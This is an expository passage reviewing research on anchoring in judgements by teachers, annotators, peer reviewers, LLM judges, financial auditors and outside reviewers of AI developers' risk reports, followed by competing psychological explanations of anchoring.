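The suggested grade was always a 5, which was wrong by three points. It was too harsh for half of the teachers, whose student had four correct answers and deserved an 8, and too lenient for the rest, whose student had one correct answer and deserved a 2. Goulas and colleagues also varied whether the suggestion came from a colleague or an AI system.

The outcome was the distance between the teacher's grade and the fair one. When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers missed the fair grade by an average of 1.38 points if it came from a colleague and 1.58 if it came from an AI. After adjusting for the teachers' subjects, counties and other characteristics, Goulas and colleagues estimate the difference at 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). Their headline figure of a 22% larger gap comes from this adjusted estimate, while the raw averages differ by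 about 14%. When the suggestion was too lenient, the averages were 1.93 for a colleague and 1.81 for an AI, which was not a significant difference.

An average miss of 1.38 points is 46% of the distance from the fair grade to the suggested one, but treating that as an anchor weight would be a mistake because no group of teachers graded the work without a suggestion. Some might have strayed from the checklist anyway. For example, many teachers dislike giving a 2, which could explain why the misses were larger for weak work whatever the source of the grade. The experiment gives firmer evidence for the narrower claim that naming an AI as the source can make people less likely to correct an unfairly low score.

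Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to perceived competence, reasoning that a strict AI seems capable. This explanation is tentative because teachers rated the AI as less able than the human colleague in both scenarios, and they gave these ratings after they had graded.

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested an AI judge of the same name. They recruited 12 people with teaching experience from universities in Taiwan to score 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing. In the first round, the raters worked without seeing EduPanel's scores or rationales. In the second, they saw both, said how far they agreed with each score, and could then revise their own. The instructions warned them that EduPanel could be wrong, but did not mention that the researchers had altered some of its scores by at least two points. The researchers discarded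 altered scores that raters could not fairly have been expected to check, which left 26 planted errors.

On the 86 scores the researchers had not changed, the raters' mean error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 of a point in the second round. Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected statistic, rose from 0.38 to 0.50. Some of this improvement was probably real. In a video on cell division, EduPanel correctly flagged that the narrator had put DNA replication at the wrong stage, a mistake all 12 raters had missed.

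However, the size of the improvement depends on how the reference scores were set. One researcher set them after reading EduPanel's comments as well as the raters' own, which favours raters who moved towards the AI. When Dong and colleagues used references built only from the blind ratings, the improvement shrank from 0.14 to between 0.05 and 0.10. There was also no control group that rated the videos a second time without the AI, so practice or a second look could explain part of the improvement. The rise in agreement does not depend on the reference scores, so Dong and colleagues offer it as independent evidence that the AI helped. But, as with suggested labels, agreement can rise whether or not the AI is right.

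The raters flagged 44% of the planted errors, giving them an agreement rating of 1 or 2 out of 5. They also flagged 10% of the AI's correct scores. They flagged larger errors more often, at 55% when the score was four points off and 29% when it was two points off. They flagged 51% of the scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh. This fits the Greek teachers' tolerance of harsh AI grades, though the comparison involves only 9 generous errors and 17 harsh ones.

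Raters who missed a planted error seldom adopted it. Raters revised 21% of their ratings beside planted errors, and only 17% of those revisions, or about 11 of the 312 ratings, moved towards the wrong score and away from the reference. They revised slightly fewer of their ratings beside correct AI scores, 17%, and those revisions were strangely concentrated. Nobody changed a rating on 81% of these items, which implies that about nine in ten raters changed their scores on the remaining 15 or so. Much of the average improvement must therefore come from a small number of items.

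The modest catch rate matters for research teams that validate an AI judge by showing people its verdicts. In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026), three people saw an AI judge's rankings and said whether they agreed, and their answers gave the judge 14 of 18 possible points. Dong and colleagues' raters gave the planted errors an average agreement of 2.73 out of 5, not far below the midpoint, so an AI judge can get a fair amount of agreement even when its verdicts are wrong.

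### The rater's own first score

In the second round, the EduPanel raters had both their own earlier scores and the AI's to start from, and they mostly kept their own. They may have had good reason to, or they may have adjusted too little because they had already committed to a number. The only way to tell is to compare their scores with those of similar raters who have the same information but no earlier scores of their own.

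*Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial in which 108 computer science researchers, mostly PhD students, reviewed an invented paper about a tool for flagging untrustworthy products. The paper's main result was in an animated chart. The control group saw the animation, in which the tool improved a score by 0.40 on a five-point scale. The experimental group saw only the first frame, in which the improvement was 0.02. After these reviewers had submitted their scores, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault, had them reload the page, and invited them to revise their reviews.

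A technical fault was a clever choice because nobody had a reason to blame the paper's authors for it. If the authors had seemed to make the mistake, reviewers might have kept their scores low as a penalty, which would look like anchoring. Both groups ended up with exactly the same paper, so without anchoring, the revised scores should match the control group's on average.

| Average score | First review, weak result | Revised review, strong result | Control group, strong result only |
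|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1–10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Quality of evidence (1–4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

The revised scores were close to the control group's, and the differences were far from significant. Only 15 of the 54 reviewers in the experimental group changed their overall score, and 28 changed no score at all. This shows why a low revision rate is weak evidence of anchoring. The better chart did not matter to many reviewers, and the control group's overall average was only half a point higher than the first-review average.

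That small gap also limits what the null result can rule out. The revised scores for quality of evidence, which the chart affected most directly, closed the whole gap, so very strong anchoring is unlikely. The revised overall scores closed about three quarters of the 0.52-point gap, and the remaining 0.13 could be chance or a real anchor weight of about a quarter. Reviewers' scores varied more than Liu and colleagues had expected. With that much variation, a simple comparison of the two averages would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 of a point, which is larger than the entire overall gap, so the trial could easily have missed moderate anchoring on the overall score.

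Confidence may also matter. Reviewers who felt fairly sure of their judgement had identical average scores in the two groups, while less confident reviewers gave revised scores about half a point below the control group's. Only 13 reviewers in each group were less confident, so Liu and colleagues treat this as a lead for further research.

The setting also made revision easier than many real ones do. The reviewers had clear new evidence minutes after their first review, and no colleagues were watching to see whether they would back down. A safety reviewer who has already defended a score in a meeting may have to back down in front of colleagues. Thomas and colleagues mention an earlier, less reassuring experiment in which judges rated documents from fake descriptions and did not adjust their ratings when they saw the real content.

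Data from actual conferences can't settle whether earlier scores anchor reviewers. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) analysed reviews for a large machine learning conference and found that a reviewer's initial score and the other reviewers' ratings were the strongest predictors of how much the reviewer's score changed after the authors replied. This could reflect pressure to conform, but a reviewer whose score is far from the others' may also have made a mistake to correct.

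Experiments on whether reviewers influence each other have had mixed results. In one cited by Liu and colleagues, 47% of reviewers changed their scores after seeing scores from fictitious reviewers. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2023), in *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions*, found no evidence that the first argument in a discussion sways the outcome. Reviewers may move towards a number more readily than towards an argument, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to show this.

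### Earlier scores in an AI judge's input

AI judges can also pass on the influence of an earlier score. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with and without a note giving an earlier score. The researchers picked that score at random, always below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when the note was there, and the largest average drop was 0.71 points. The note also called the text a revision and gave an attempt number, so the earlier score may not account for the whole drop. In a separate test on 222 messages that an older classifier had labelled wrongly, GPT-4.1 corrected 22% of the labels when it judged the messages without seeing those labels, but only 11% when the wrong label was included. A warning to ignore earlier results prevented the loss of accuracy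 in a related test on messages, but did not reduce the drop in a test of numerical scoring. All eight models are older than today's leading ones, which may respond differently. Where the effect persists, a human reviewer who sees the AI judge's score beside the earlier one may mistake them for two independent opinions, although the judge's score partly repeats the earlier one.

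## Prior figures in audits and safety reviews

Auditors usually see a number before doing any work of their own. The client's books state what its investments are worth, last year's file contains the previous auditor's figure or opinion, and a colleague may already have drafted a risk rating. These prior figures act much like the suggested labels and scores that annotators see, except that the person who supplied the number often has a stake in it. Pomeranz (1990), in *Evaluation of Management’s Judgements*, warned that some auditors had tended to "audit to" what management told them, and identified this habit as anchoring.

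People who review AI developers' safety claims are in a similar position when they receive the developer's own risk level at the start, but the experiments described here tested financial auditors.

### How much weight a prior figure deserves

Last year's figure is evidence, because many quantities change slowly. Suppose an auditor wants to know what share of the money owed to a client will never be paid. Last year's share was 4%, and her own sample of this year's accounts points to 7%. The share typically changes by about 1 percentage point a year, and estimates from samples like hers are typically off by about 2 points. The best weight for last year's figure is then:

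weight = (sampling error)² ÷ ((sampling error)² + (yearly change)²) = 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8

Her estimate should be 4.6%, much nearer to last year's figure than to her own. But suppose the client has started selling to riskier customers, so a change of 4 points would be unsurprising. The weight on last year's figure then falls to 4 ÷ (4 + 16) = 0.2, and the estimate rises to 6.4%. If she still says 4.6%, she is giving last year's figure too much weight.

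The formula assumes that last year's figure was accurate at the time and that neither number is slanted. A client's own book value may be slanted, because managers often prefer one answer to another, so it deserves less weight than an equally precise figure from someone with no stake in the answer.

Auditors seldom know the quantities in the formula, but an audit firm can check its past work for signs that its auditors gave last year's figure too much weight. If they regularly adjust too little from that figure, the eventual results will tend to lie further from it than their estimates did. The firm needs to see this pattern across many accounts, since one such miss proves nothing.

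Researchers can test whether a prior figure influences auditors by giving groups of auditors the same evidence but different prior figures. As with any informative anchor, a difference between the groups' judgements does not prove a mistake unless the researchers have an independent standard for how much weight the figure should get.

### Anchoring on book values and sample results

Joyce and Biddle (1981), in *Anchoring and adjustment in probabilistic inference in auditing*, designed experiments to test whether auditors combine uncertain evidence as the formal rules of decision-making require or instead anchor and adjust. A question about fraud from their research is still used as a classroom exercise. In Bazerman's version, in *Judgment and Decision Making*, people first say whether more than 10 in every 1,000 companies audited by the four largest accounting firms have significant fraud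 among their executives, and then estimate the number. Other people answer the same question with 200 in place of 10.

When Bazerman runs the exercise in class, most students think 10 is too low or 200 is too high, but those shown 10 give estimates about half as large as those shown 200. Most also say the number did not affect them. These results come from students rather than the 1981 auditors, and they concern a general fact about fraud, which an auditor never has to certify.

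Kinney and Uecker (1982) used tasks closer to an auditor's work. Their participants were audit seniors, who run audits from day to day. In one task, the seniors carried out an analytical review, comparing a client's recorded figures with the figures one would expect. The anchor was the book value. The results were consistent with anchoring, and Kinney and Uecker concluded that auditors may need to form their expectation before they look at the client's number.

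The other task was compliance testing, in which auditors check a sample of transactions to see whether the client's staff followed the company's controls. The anchor was the sample's error rate, which is good evidence but easy to rely on too heavily. For example, if an auditor finds 2 errors in 50 transactions, the sample rate is 4%. But even if the true rate were 12%, a sample of 50 would contain two or fewer errors about one time in twenty. An auditor who starts at 4% and adds a little for safety might settle on 6%, and could then approve controls that actually fail 12% of the time. The seniors' judgements were again consistent with anchoring. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants drew on this part of the research when it wrote its standard on audit sampling.

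Neither result shows which number the auditors started from, since a testing task contains several. Butler compared the candidates, including even odds and the values stated in the problem, but none explained the answers well. Experienced auditors instead seemed to start their risk assessments from an "internal anchor" of 5 to 10%. That range may come from habit, as auditors commonly plan samples around a 5 or 10% risk of reaching the wrong conclusion. If so, removing every number from the file would not remove this anchor.

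A figure from last year can even reduce anchoring on a current one. Presutti (1995), in *Anchor and adjustment heuristic effect on audit judgement*, asked auditors from accounting firms and a government audit service to estimate a client's overall error rate from a sample. Adding the previous year's test results appeared to reduce anchoring on the current sample, because the auditors became less confident that the sample showed an acceptable overall error rate. Bahník and colleagues found a similar effect with animal weights, where a second reference point nearly removed the influence of the first. Hiding last year's results from auditors could therefore make them rely more on the remaining figure.

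Henrizi, Himmelsbach and Hunziker (2021), in *Anchoring and adjustment effects on audit judgments*, found anchoring among 85 auditors in Switzerland who worked on simplified analytical reviews. The effect varied with firm size, experience and knowledge of anchoring. Auditors who knew about anchoring were less prone to it, but they may also have differed in other ways, such as training or interest in the subject. Henrizi and colleagues caution that such a small sample may not represent the profession.

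In these experiments the anchor was a single number, but a client can also influence an auditor through its choice of several numbers. *Outside auditors should be wary of information provided by management, study shows* (McCune, 2017), a university press release, describes an experiment by the accounting researcher Nate Newton and co-authors. Practising auditors estimated what a fire at a fictional company would cost it. All of them knew the full range of possible costs. One group saw company estimates clustered around the total that management preferred, and the other saw company estimates spread more evenly over the range.

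Auditors who saw the clustered estimates were more than twice as likely to approve management's figure. Newton concluded that they had been "completely influenced by management's estimates". That is stronger than the result supports, because the press release gives no approval rates. If approval rose from 10% to just over 20%, for example, most auditors who saw the clustered estimates would still not have approved the figure.

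The company chose the scenarios behind its clustered estimates and had a preferred answer, so auditors had reason to question the estimates, even though a company that has investigated a fire may know which costs are likely. Under auditing standards, auditors should consider whether management has looked at alternative assumptions. The clustered estimates let management appear to have done so without considering any figure far from the one it wanted.

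### Following an earlier opinion

Last year's file often contains a conclusion as well as figures. Muñoz-Izquierdo, Camacho-Miñano and colleagues tested the influence of such conclusions in *Is auditor financial decision-making affected by prior audit report information?* (2024). In their first experiment, 175 auditors with less than a year of experience each read about a fictional manufacturing company and recommended an audit opinion. Some read about a company in obviously poor financial condition, while others read about one that had difficulties but ambiguous prospects.

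The researchers also varied the previous year's audit opinion. Some auditors saw none, and others saw a clean opinion, a clean opinion with a paragraph drawing attention to a problem, or a going-concern qualification, which warns that the company may not survive. The table shows how often the auditors then gave a negative opinion of their own, meaning a qualification of any kind. Each percentage is based on 19 to 25 auditors.

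| Last year's opinion | Company in poor condition | Company in ambiguous condition |
|---|---|---|
| None shown | 64% | 37% |
| Clean | 50% | 28% |
| Clean, with a paragraph on a problem | 70% | 44% |
| Going-concern qualification | 75% | 71% |

The experiment included a group that saw no earlier opinion, a baseline that many anchoring experiments lack. In the ambiguous case, the going-concern qualification raised the share of negative opinions from 37% to 71%, a difference that chance would rarely produce. The clean opinion lowered it from 37% to 28%, a difference of about two people. For the company in poor condition, none of the comparisons between opinions was statistically significant. The experiment therefore gives firm evidence that an earlier warning makes novices more negative when the accounts are ambiguous, but much weaker evidence that a clean opinion makes them complacent, which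 is the greater worry in a safety audit.

Muñoz-Izquierdo and colleagues treat the influence of last year's opinion as a bias because they argue that the opinion should be irrelevant. But a going-concern qualification is a professional's judgement, based on a full audit, that the company was in danger of failing. A new auditor with only a short summary has good reason to take it seriously, especially when the accounts are ambiguous. Without a standard for how far the warning should have moved the novices, we can't tell whether a rise of 34 percentage points was too large, too small or about right.

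This effect also differs from anchoring on a number. The opinions were categories, and Muñoz-Izquierdo and colleagues call the effect confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence that supports an initial view. Establishing confirmation bias requires showing both that an earlier verdict influenced people and that they searched for or weighed the evidence selectively.

The researchers recorded how long people spent on each document. In the ambiguous case, the 17 novices who followed the going-concern warning spent an average of 100 seconds on the three financial statements and the audit report, while the 7 who gave a positive opinion despite the warning spent 45 seconds. This difference is inconclusive because the followers could have been looking for support for the warning, or they could simply have been more thorough. Times also varied widely between people, and spending two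 minutes on a set of accounts is very different from doing a real audit.

The participants may not have fully understood the task. They chose a going-concern qualification for 18% of the ambiguous companies but only 9% of those in poor condition, which were in greater danger. They did give the companies in poor condition more negative opinions overall, mostly by qualifying the accounts for other reasons.

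A second experiment added 83 auditors at three levels of seniority, and Muñoz-Izquierdo and colleagues report that experience reduced the influence of the earlier opinion. But only 20 of these auditors were seniors, and the design had eight conditions, which leaves two or three seniors in each.

### A good record on something else

An earlier result can affect an audit even when it concerns a different asset. In *The Impact of Prior Estimate Accuracy and Evidence Strength on Auditors’ Scrutiny*, Bhattacharjee, Moreno and Wright studied "Level 3" investments, which have no observable market price. To value one, a company forecasts the investment's income and converts it to a present value using a discount rate. A lower rate produces a higher valuation.

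In the experiment, 63 audit seniors with an average of 44 months' experience checked a fictional client's rate of 11%. The client supported it with three comparable companies. The one most like the investment used 14.5%, a less similar one used 10.5%, and the least similar used 9%. In half of the conditions, the client's past valuations of other Level 3 investments had turned out to be accurate, and in the other half, the client had later had to reduce them substantially.

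| Average judgement | Accurate record | Inaccurate record |
|---|---|---|
| Scrutiny the client's inputs need (1–9) | 5.33 | 6.57 |
| Reasonableness of the least similar company (1–7) | 3.45 | 2.30 |
| Discount rate the auditor would use | 12.38% | 14.03% |

The first difference is proper because a record of bad estimates is a reason to look harder at new ones, which is why American auditing standards tell auditors to compare past estimates with actual results. The second is a mistake because how closely a company resembles the investment depends on its industry, products, age and size, none of which changes with the client's record. Auditors who heard about a good record even rated a very dissimilar company about as highly as a moderately dissimilar one, while those who heard about a bad record distinguished between the two.

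The discount rates gave the client an average gain of about $6.7 million after an accurate record and $3.7 million after an inaccurate one. The auditors who knew of the accurate record were also less likely to say they would call their manager straight away or judge the value overstated.

To find out what the discount rate should be, Bhattacharjee and colleagues consulted ten audit partners with an average of 14 years' experience. The partners saw the case without any history and chose rates of 14% or more, averaging 14.7%. When they then learned the client's record, all ten said it would not change their view of the comparable companies, and nine kept the same rate. This is good evidence for a rate of at least 14%, but weaker evidence that the record should have no influence on the rate, because the partners had already committed to a number. An honest record might reasonably make an auditor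 somewhat more willing to trust the client's 11%, but it doesn't make poorly matched companies a better comparison.

Both groups of seniors saw the same 11%, so the experiment does not measure how much that figure influenced them. It shows a halo effect, in which a general impression of someone affects judgements of unrelated details. The impression determined how readily the seniors accepted the client's number and the evidence for it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found the same pattern in a second experiment, in which the client's record concerned a different accounting task involving stock that had lost its value.

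AI developers also build up track records. A company whose last three safety reports held up may deserve lighter scrutiny of its methods, but that record doesn't make a weak test in the fourth report any stronger. Simply hiding the record from reviewers isn't the remedy, because they need it to decide where to look hardest.

### Evidence from actual audits

Experiments do not show whether these effects persist in real audits, where teams work for weeks and may face legal liability for mistakes. *Archival Evidence on Bias in Auditors’ Assessment of Client Risk* uses audit records to examine a different reference point, the other clients of the same office. It finds that, after controlling for a client's actual risk, auditors act more conservatively when the client looks risky compared with the office's other clients. Such clients also pay higher fees and are more likely to change auditors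 in the following period.

The study attributes this to anchoring on the other clients' risk levels, but the direction fits a contrast effect better. An auditor who anchored on a safe group of clients and adjusted too little would underestimate a risky newcomer's risk and be less conservative. The auditors in these records were more conservative, much as relevance assessors became harsher after a long run of good documents.

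These records have a further weakness, because companies choose their own auditors rather than being assigned to offices at random. A company that appears in the statistics to be as risky as others may have problems that only its auditor can see. An office with mostly safe clients may be strict by policy, which could be why its clients are safe. Higher fees could reflect extra work that the client needed. Random assignment would remove these explanations. Safety inspectorates that send inspectors to sites on a rota come closer to it, although the previous site's result may still reflect the neighbourhood or the type of business.

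### Outside reviews of AI developers

Some AI developers publish reports on the risks of their models and invite outsiders to assess them. An early example is the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argued in its report that the risk of its models contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage was "very low but not negligible". METR received this conclusion and the argument for it, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, and the evidence Anthropic had used to rule out a higher danger level.

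METR then assessed the report claim by claim, rating the reasoning and the information behind each claim and stating whether it agreed. It also asked Anthropic to complete a checklist of key assumptions, requested more evidence and interviewed staff. METR used much the same format for two reports on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, titled *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) and *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The second considers whether the model could automate scientific research in dangerous ways.

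| Review | Claims assessed | Agree | Mostly agree | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot report on sabotage, 2025 | 16 | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| Opus 4.6, sabotage, 2026 | 15 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Opus 4.6, automated research, 2026 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

METR rejected none of the 36 claims and accepted the developer's overall risk level each time. An anchored reviewer would produce this pattern, but so would an unbiased reviewer if the developer had made careful claims. The review format resembles the emissions task in which Beck and colleagues asked annotators whether a suggested figure was correct. In a full independent assessment, outside reviewers would gather the evidence and build their own case.

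METR found significant problems in the reasoning behind 8 of the 15 claims in the second review and 3 of the 5 in the third. In the third review, it wrote that Anthropic's evidence alone would probably have led it to disagree that the risk was very low. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and months of public use without credible reports that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. Criticizing the argument does not rule out anchoring on the conclusion, since a reviewer may look for new reasons to keep a rating after the original ones fail. But METR's reasons for agreeing are substantial, and it obtained some of them independently of Anthropic.

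A blind rating would help separate the two possibilities. In its account of the third review, METR describes no step in which reviewers recorded their own risk estimate before learning Anthropic's. By then METR had also completed most of its sabotage review of the same model, so its reviewers had a prior verdict of their own to be consistent with.

Changes between drafts are just as hard to interpret. An earlier version of the pilot review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR explains that Anthropic fixed many of the problems in its report or answered them in other ways, and that some of the final issues were new. A review should lead to changes like these, but discussion with a developer can also move reviewers towards its view without any new evidence. Readers can't tell from the totals alone how much of either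 took place.

Not every shift towards the developer's view would be anchoring. A reviewer might soften a judgement to keep good relations, and a blind rating would not remove that incentive. Anthropic controlled access to the confidential evidence, and during the third review it had a general right to veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR aims to limit such control to redactions in future.

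Anchors may also affect the evidence before it reaches a reviewer. Anthropic based its conclusion about automated research mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey described its key section as covering capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR warned that this wording might anchor employees towards understating what the model could do. The wording contains no number, so it is closer to a leading question than to an anchor in the strict sense, but respondents can infer from it which answer their employer expects.

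Five of the employees at first gave an answer other than the lowest one available. Anthropic contacted them to clarify their answers, and reported that they had either been judging a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR considered this a minor issue and had no reason to suspect strong pressure, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. Even friendly follow-up has a one-sided effect if only people with worrying answers receive it. Some of the other eleven might also have raised their estimates on reflection, but Anthropic's summary gives no indication that anyone asked them. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected that the original report had counted this person among those who thought the model fell short.

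Some developers' ratings get no outside review. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in the company's governance, may request one. It had not done so at the time of the report, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anyone who reviews the company's report now will already know its published risk level.

Experiments on AI safety reviewers appear to be rare, if they exist at all, and none of the studies described here is one. A direct test would give every reviewer the same evidence but vary the developer's conclusion, which would be "very low", "moderate" or left out, and then compare the risk levels the reviewers chose. The studies of financial auditors are a reason to suspect anchoring in AI safety reviews, but they can't show how large the effect is there.

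### Answer formats and estimates of extinction risk

The answer options on a form can influence a judgement as much as an earlier figure. In Anthropic's survey, the lowest option for the key question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who believed the chance was 40% and one who believed it was 0.1% had to tick the same box. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage.

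In a related experiment from Newton's research, which McCune also describes, auditors rated the risk that a company's financial statements were wrong because of weak internal controls. When they could choose only "low" or "high", 37% chose "low". When "moderate" was also available, only 13% chose "low". Some auditors in the first group probably used "low" to mean "not high", so the difference may reflect what the word meant rather than a change in how risky the company seemed. Either way, the two-option scale makes the company look safer to anyone who reads the audit.

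The largest effect of this kind comes from estimates of the risk of human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for this estimate in two ways. Their median answer was 5% when they answered in percentages, and about 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds after seeing examples of other unlikely events expressed that way. The first estimate is about 750,000 times the second. A reader's comment on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, which introduced the institute's report on its forecasting tournament, described the drop as six orders of magnitude, slightly more than the actual figure.

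The drop may overstate the anchoring effect, because the two versions differed in both format and examples. The examples may have acted as anchors by suggesting that very small probabilities were normal answers, but the format could have produced much of the drop by itself. People who answer in percentages tend to use round whole numbers, and someone who considers extinction extremely unlikely may write 1% because 0.00001% does not occur to them. Odds make it easy to express a tiny chance by adding zeros.

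To separate the two causes, researchers would need four groups, answering in percentages or odds, with or without examples. They would also need to vary the examples, since "1 in 100" and "1 in 100 million" should shift answers in different directions if people anchor on them. Even then, researchers could not tell which format gives the better estimate, because nobody knows the true probability. Specialists with settled views might also shift much less than the public, most of whom have probably never tried to put a number on extinction.

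## Competing explanations of why anchors pull judgements

Psychologists have proposed several explanations for why anchors pull judgements, and a remedy that works on one cause may do nothing about another. Measuring the size of the pull does not show what causes it.

Suppose a rater is scoring the harmfulness of a chatbot's answer from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most severe. She would have said 5 on her own, but the screen shows that an earlier reviewer gave the answer an 8, and she says 7. Her score has moved two thirds of the way from her own view to the anchor, the earlier reviewer's 8. At least four explanations can account for this shift.

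### Stopping too soon

Tversky and Kahneman only sketched how insufficient adjustment works. The psychologists Epley and Gilovich later turned the idea into a procedure, which *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) describes as a loop of testing and moving. The rater asks whether 8 is plausible. It seems too high, so she moves to 7.5 and asks again. That still seems high, so she moves to 7, finds it plausible and stops.

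The reviewer stopped adjusting as soon as she reached a score she found plausible. If every score from 3 to 7 seems plausible to her, her best guess is 5, but she stopped at 7 because she started from a higher score. Had the earlier reviewer given a 2, she would have stopped at 3, which is four points lower but also seems plausible to her.

Röseler and colleagues added time to this account with a simple formula:

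distance moved = completed steps × step size, up to a maximum number of steps

The number of completed steps is the time spent so far divided by the time per step, rounded down. If the rater moves half a point per step and each step takes 4 seconds, then after 10 seconds she has completed two steps, so she has moved one point and answers 7. If she can take at most four steps, she reaches 6 after 16 seconds and stays there however long she waits.

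Her final score of 7 could therefore have either of two causes. She may have run out of time before reaching 6, or she may have been satisfied with 7, in which case she would not have moved more than two steps even with extra time.

Röseler and colleagues cite a price negotiation experiment in which participants wrote down each adjustment they made. The adjustments ran in one direction and shrank as people went on, so the formula's constant step size is a simplification. But writing down the steps may have changed how participants thought. In four preregistered studies, Röseler and colleagues found no sign that time limits strengthen anchoring, and they now suggest that people move back and forth instead of steadily away from the anchor.

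Chapman and Johnson (1999), in *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values*, raise a different objection. In Jacowitz and Kahneman's study, anchors biased students' judgements of whether the true value was higher or lower than the anchor, before the students gave any estimate. Chapman and Johnson argue that people cannot adjust an estimate they have not yet made, so anchoring does not require adjustment. The argument is strong but not conclusive, because a student might silently make a rough estimate to decide whether the true value is higher or lower.

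People may also stop adjusting early because a large move feels extreme. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports seven studies with 5,279 participants. In six of them, people were less likely to adjust beyond a given amount when that amount was close to the largest adjustment allowed. The limit gave no information about the right answer, but it changed how drastic the same move seemed. On this view, a rater may hesitate to change a score from 8 to 2 partly because 2 is near the end of the scale.

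On rating forms with sliders, raters adjust by physically moving the slider from a starting position. In *The long and short of it*, LeBoeuf and Shafir had people reproduce a length, a weight or a loudness by adjusting a starting stimulus. People who increased a small stimulus ended up lower than people who decreased a large one. People who chose their own starting point also ended up low, perhaps because they started from almost nothing. A severity slider that rests at the bottom of its scale may therefore act as a low anchor, even though the form contains no suggested score.

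### Finding evidence that fits

On the second account, the rater asks whether the answer could be an 8, which leads her to look for reasons that it might be. She notices the most alarming sentence and passes over the warning that follows it. When she then chooses a score, she recalls the alarming sentence, and 7 seems right without any adjustment from the 8.

The theory is called selective accessibility because the anchor makes some of a person's knowledge more accessible than the rest. Strack and Mussweiler set it out in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (1997) and developed it in *Hypothesis-Consistent Testing and Semantic Priming in the Anchoring Paradigm* (1999). Chapman and Johnson describe several of Strack and Mussweiler's experiments. In one, people considered whether Germany's average annual temperature was above or below a given figure, and then had to recognise words.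 They recognised words such as "snow" faster after a low figure, and words such as "sun" faster after a high one. In another, people who had considered a high figure for the length of the river Elbe tended to list thoughts that implied a long river.

The theory also explains why an anchor's meaning matters. When Strack and Mussweiler gave people a number as the height of the Brandenburg Gate, it influenced their estimates of the gate's height but not its width. According to the theory, this is because facts that make the gate seem tall are little use for judging its width.

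Later tests have failed to support the theory. In *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory of anchoring*, Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019) tried to reproduce a finding from *The use of category and exemplar knowledge in the solution of anchoring tasks*. They had meant to use it as a signature test for when selective accessibility was at work. Four experiments with that test failed to find the effect, as did a fifth with a different method, though anchoring itself remained robust. Harris and colleagues also concluded that the reasoning behind some of the earlier tests was shaky, which makes the failures less decisive against the theory.

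*Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value* (Bahník, 2021) tested more directly what comes to mind. Participants compared something with an anchor, then named an example from the same category. For example, someone who had considered the price of a typical car might be asked to name a car. The theory predicts that a high anchor will bring high-valued examples to mind, but the examples were not biased towards the anchor. People who named high-valued examples did give higher estimates, so they apparently used what came to mind. A single example reveals only a little of what someone is thinking, so the study could have missed a weaker bias.

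Selective accessibility can also account for a result that is hard to explain with the rival accounts. In *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, Bahník and Strack asked people to compare New York's average annual temperature with 102 °F. These people then gave higher estimates for winter temperatures than people who had made no comparison, but not for summer temperatures. A low anchor of −4 °F lowered estimates for summer but not for winter. On this account, people estimating summer temperatures already think of hot days, so a hot anchor adds nothing, whereas people estimating winter temperatures would not normally have hot days in mind.

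Röseler and colleagues describe the theory as falsified. The failed replications do remove much of its support, but the New York result is a reason to think the process occurs in some settings.

### A shifted scale

Frederick and Mochon proposed that an anchor changes how people use numbers, not what they believe. Next to an 8, a 5 looks small to the rater. She still thinks the answer is moderately harmful, but 7 now seems to be the number that means "moderately harmful". If she had to describe the answer in words, or say which of two answers was worse, she would respond as though she had never seen the 8.

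This theory, known as scale distortion, fits the wolf and giraffe experiments, in which an estimate of one animal's weight influenced the next. *Anchoring without scale distortion* (Bahník, 2021) describes another finding that the theory explains. An anchor influenced estimates of a camera's price about equally whether people had compared the anchor with the price of a camera or a GPS device. Evidence about GPS devices is of little use for estimating a camera's price, so a shift in how people use the price scale is the simpler explanation.

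Bahník then tested the theory with 512 people in Prague. A device like a slot machine produced a random number from 1 to 1,000, and participants said whether an object, such as the Eiffel Tower, was larger or smaller than that many metres. They did this for 13 objects, each with a new number, and then estimated all 13 sizes in the same order. Twelve other questions in metres therefore came between each anchor and its estimate, and each should have shifted the scale again.

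The original anchors still affected estimates, which differed by about 234 metres between the lowest and highest possible anchors (an anchoring index of 0.23). The anchor of the previous object in the list had an estimated effect of 18 metres, which is not distinguishable from zero. If a shifted scale were the main cause, the most recent numbers should have had the largest effect.

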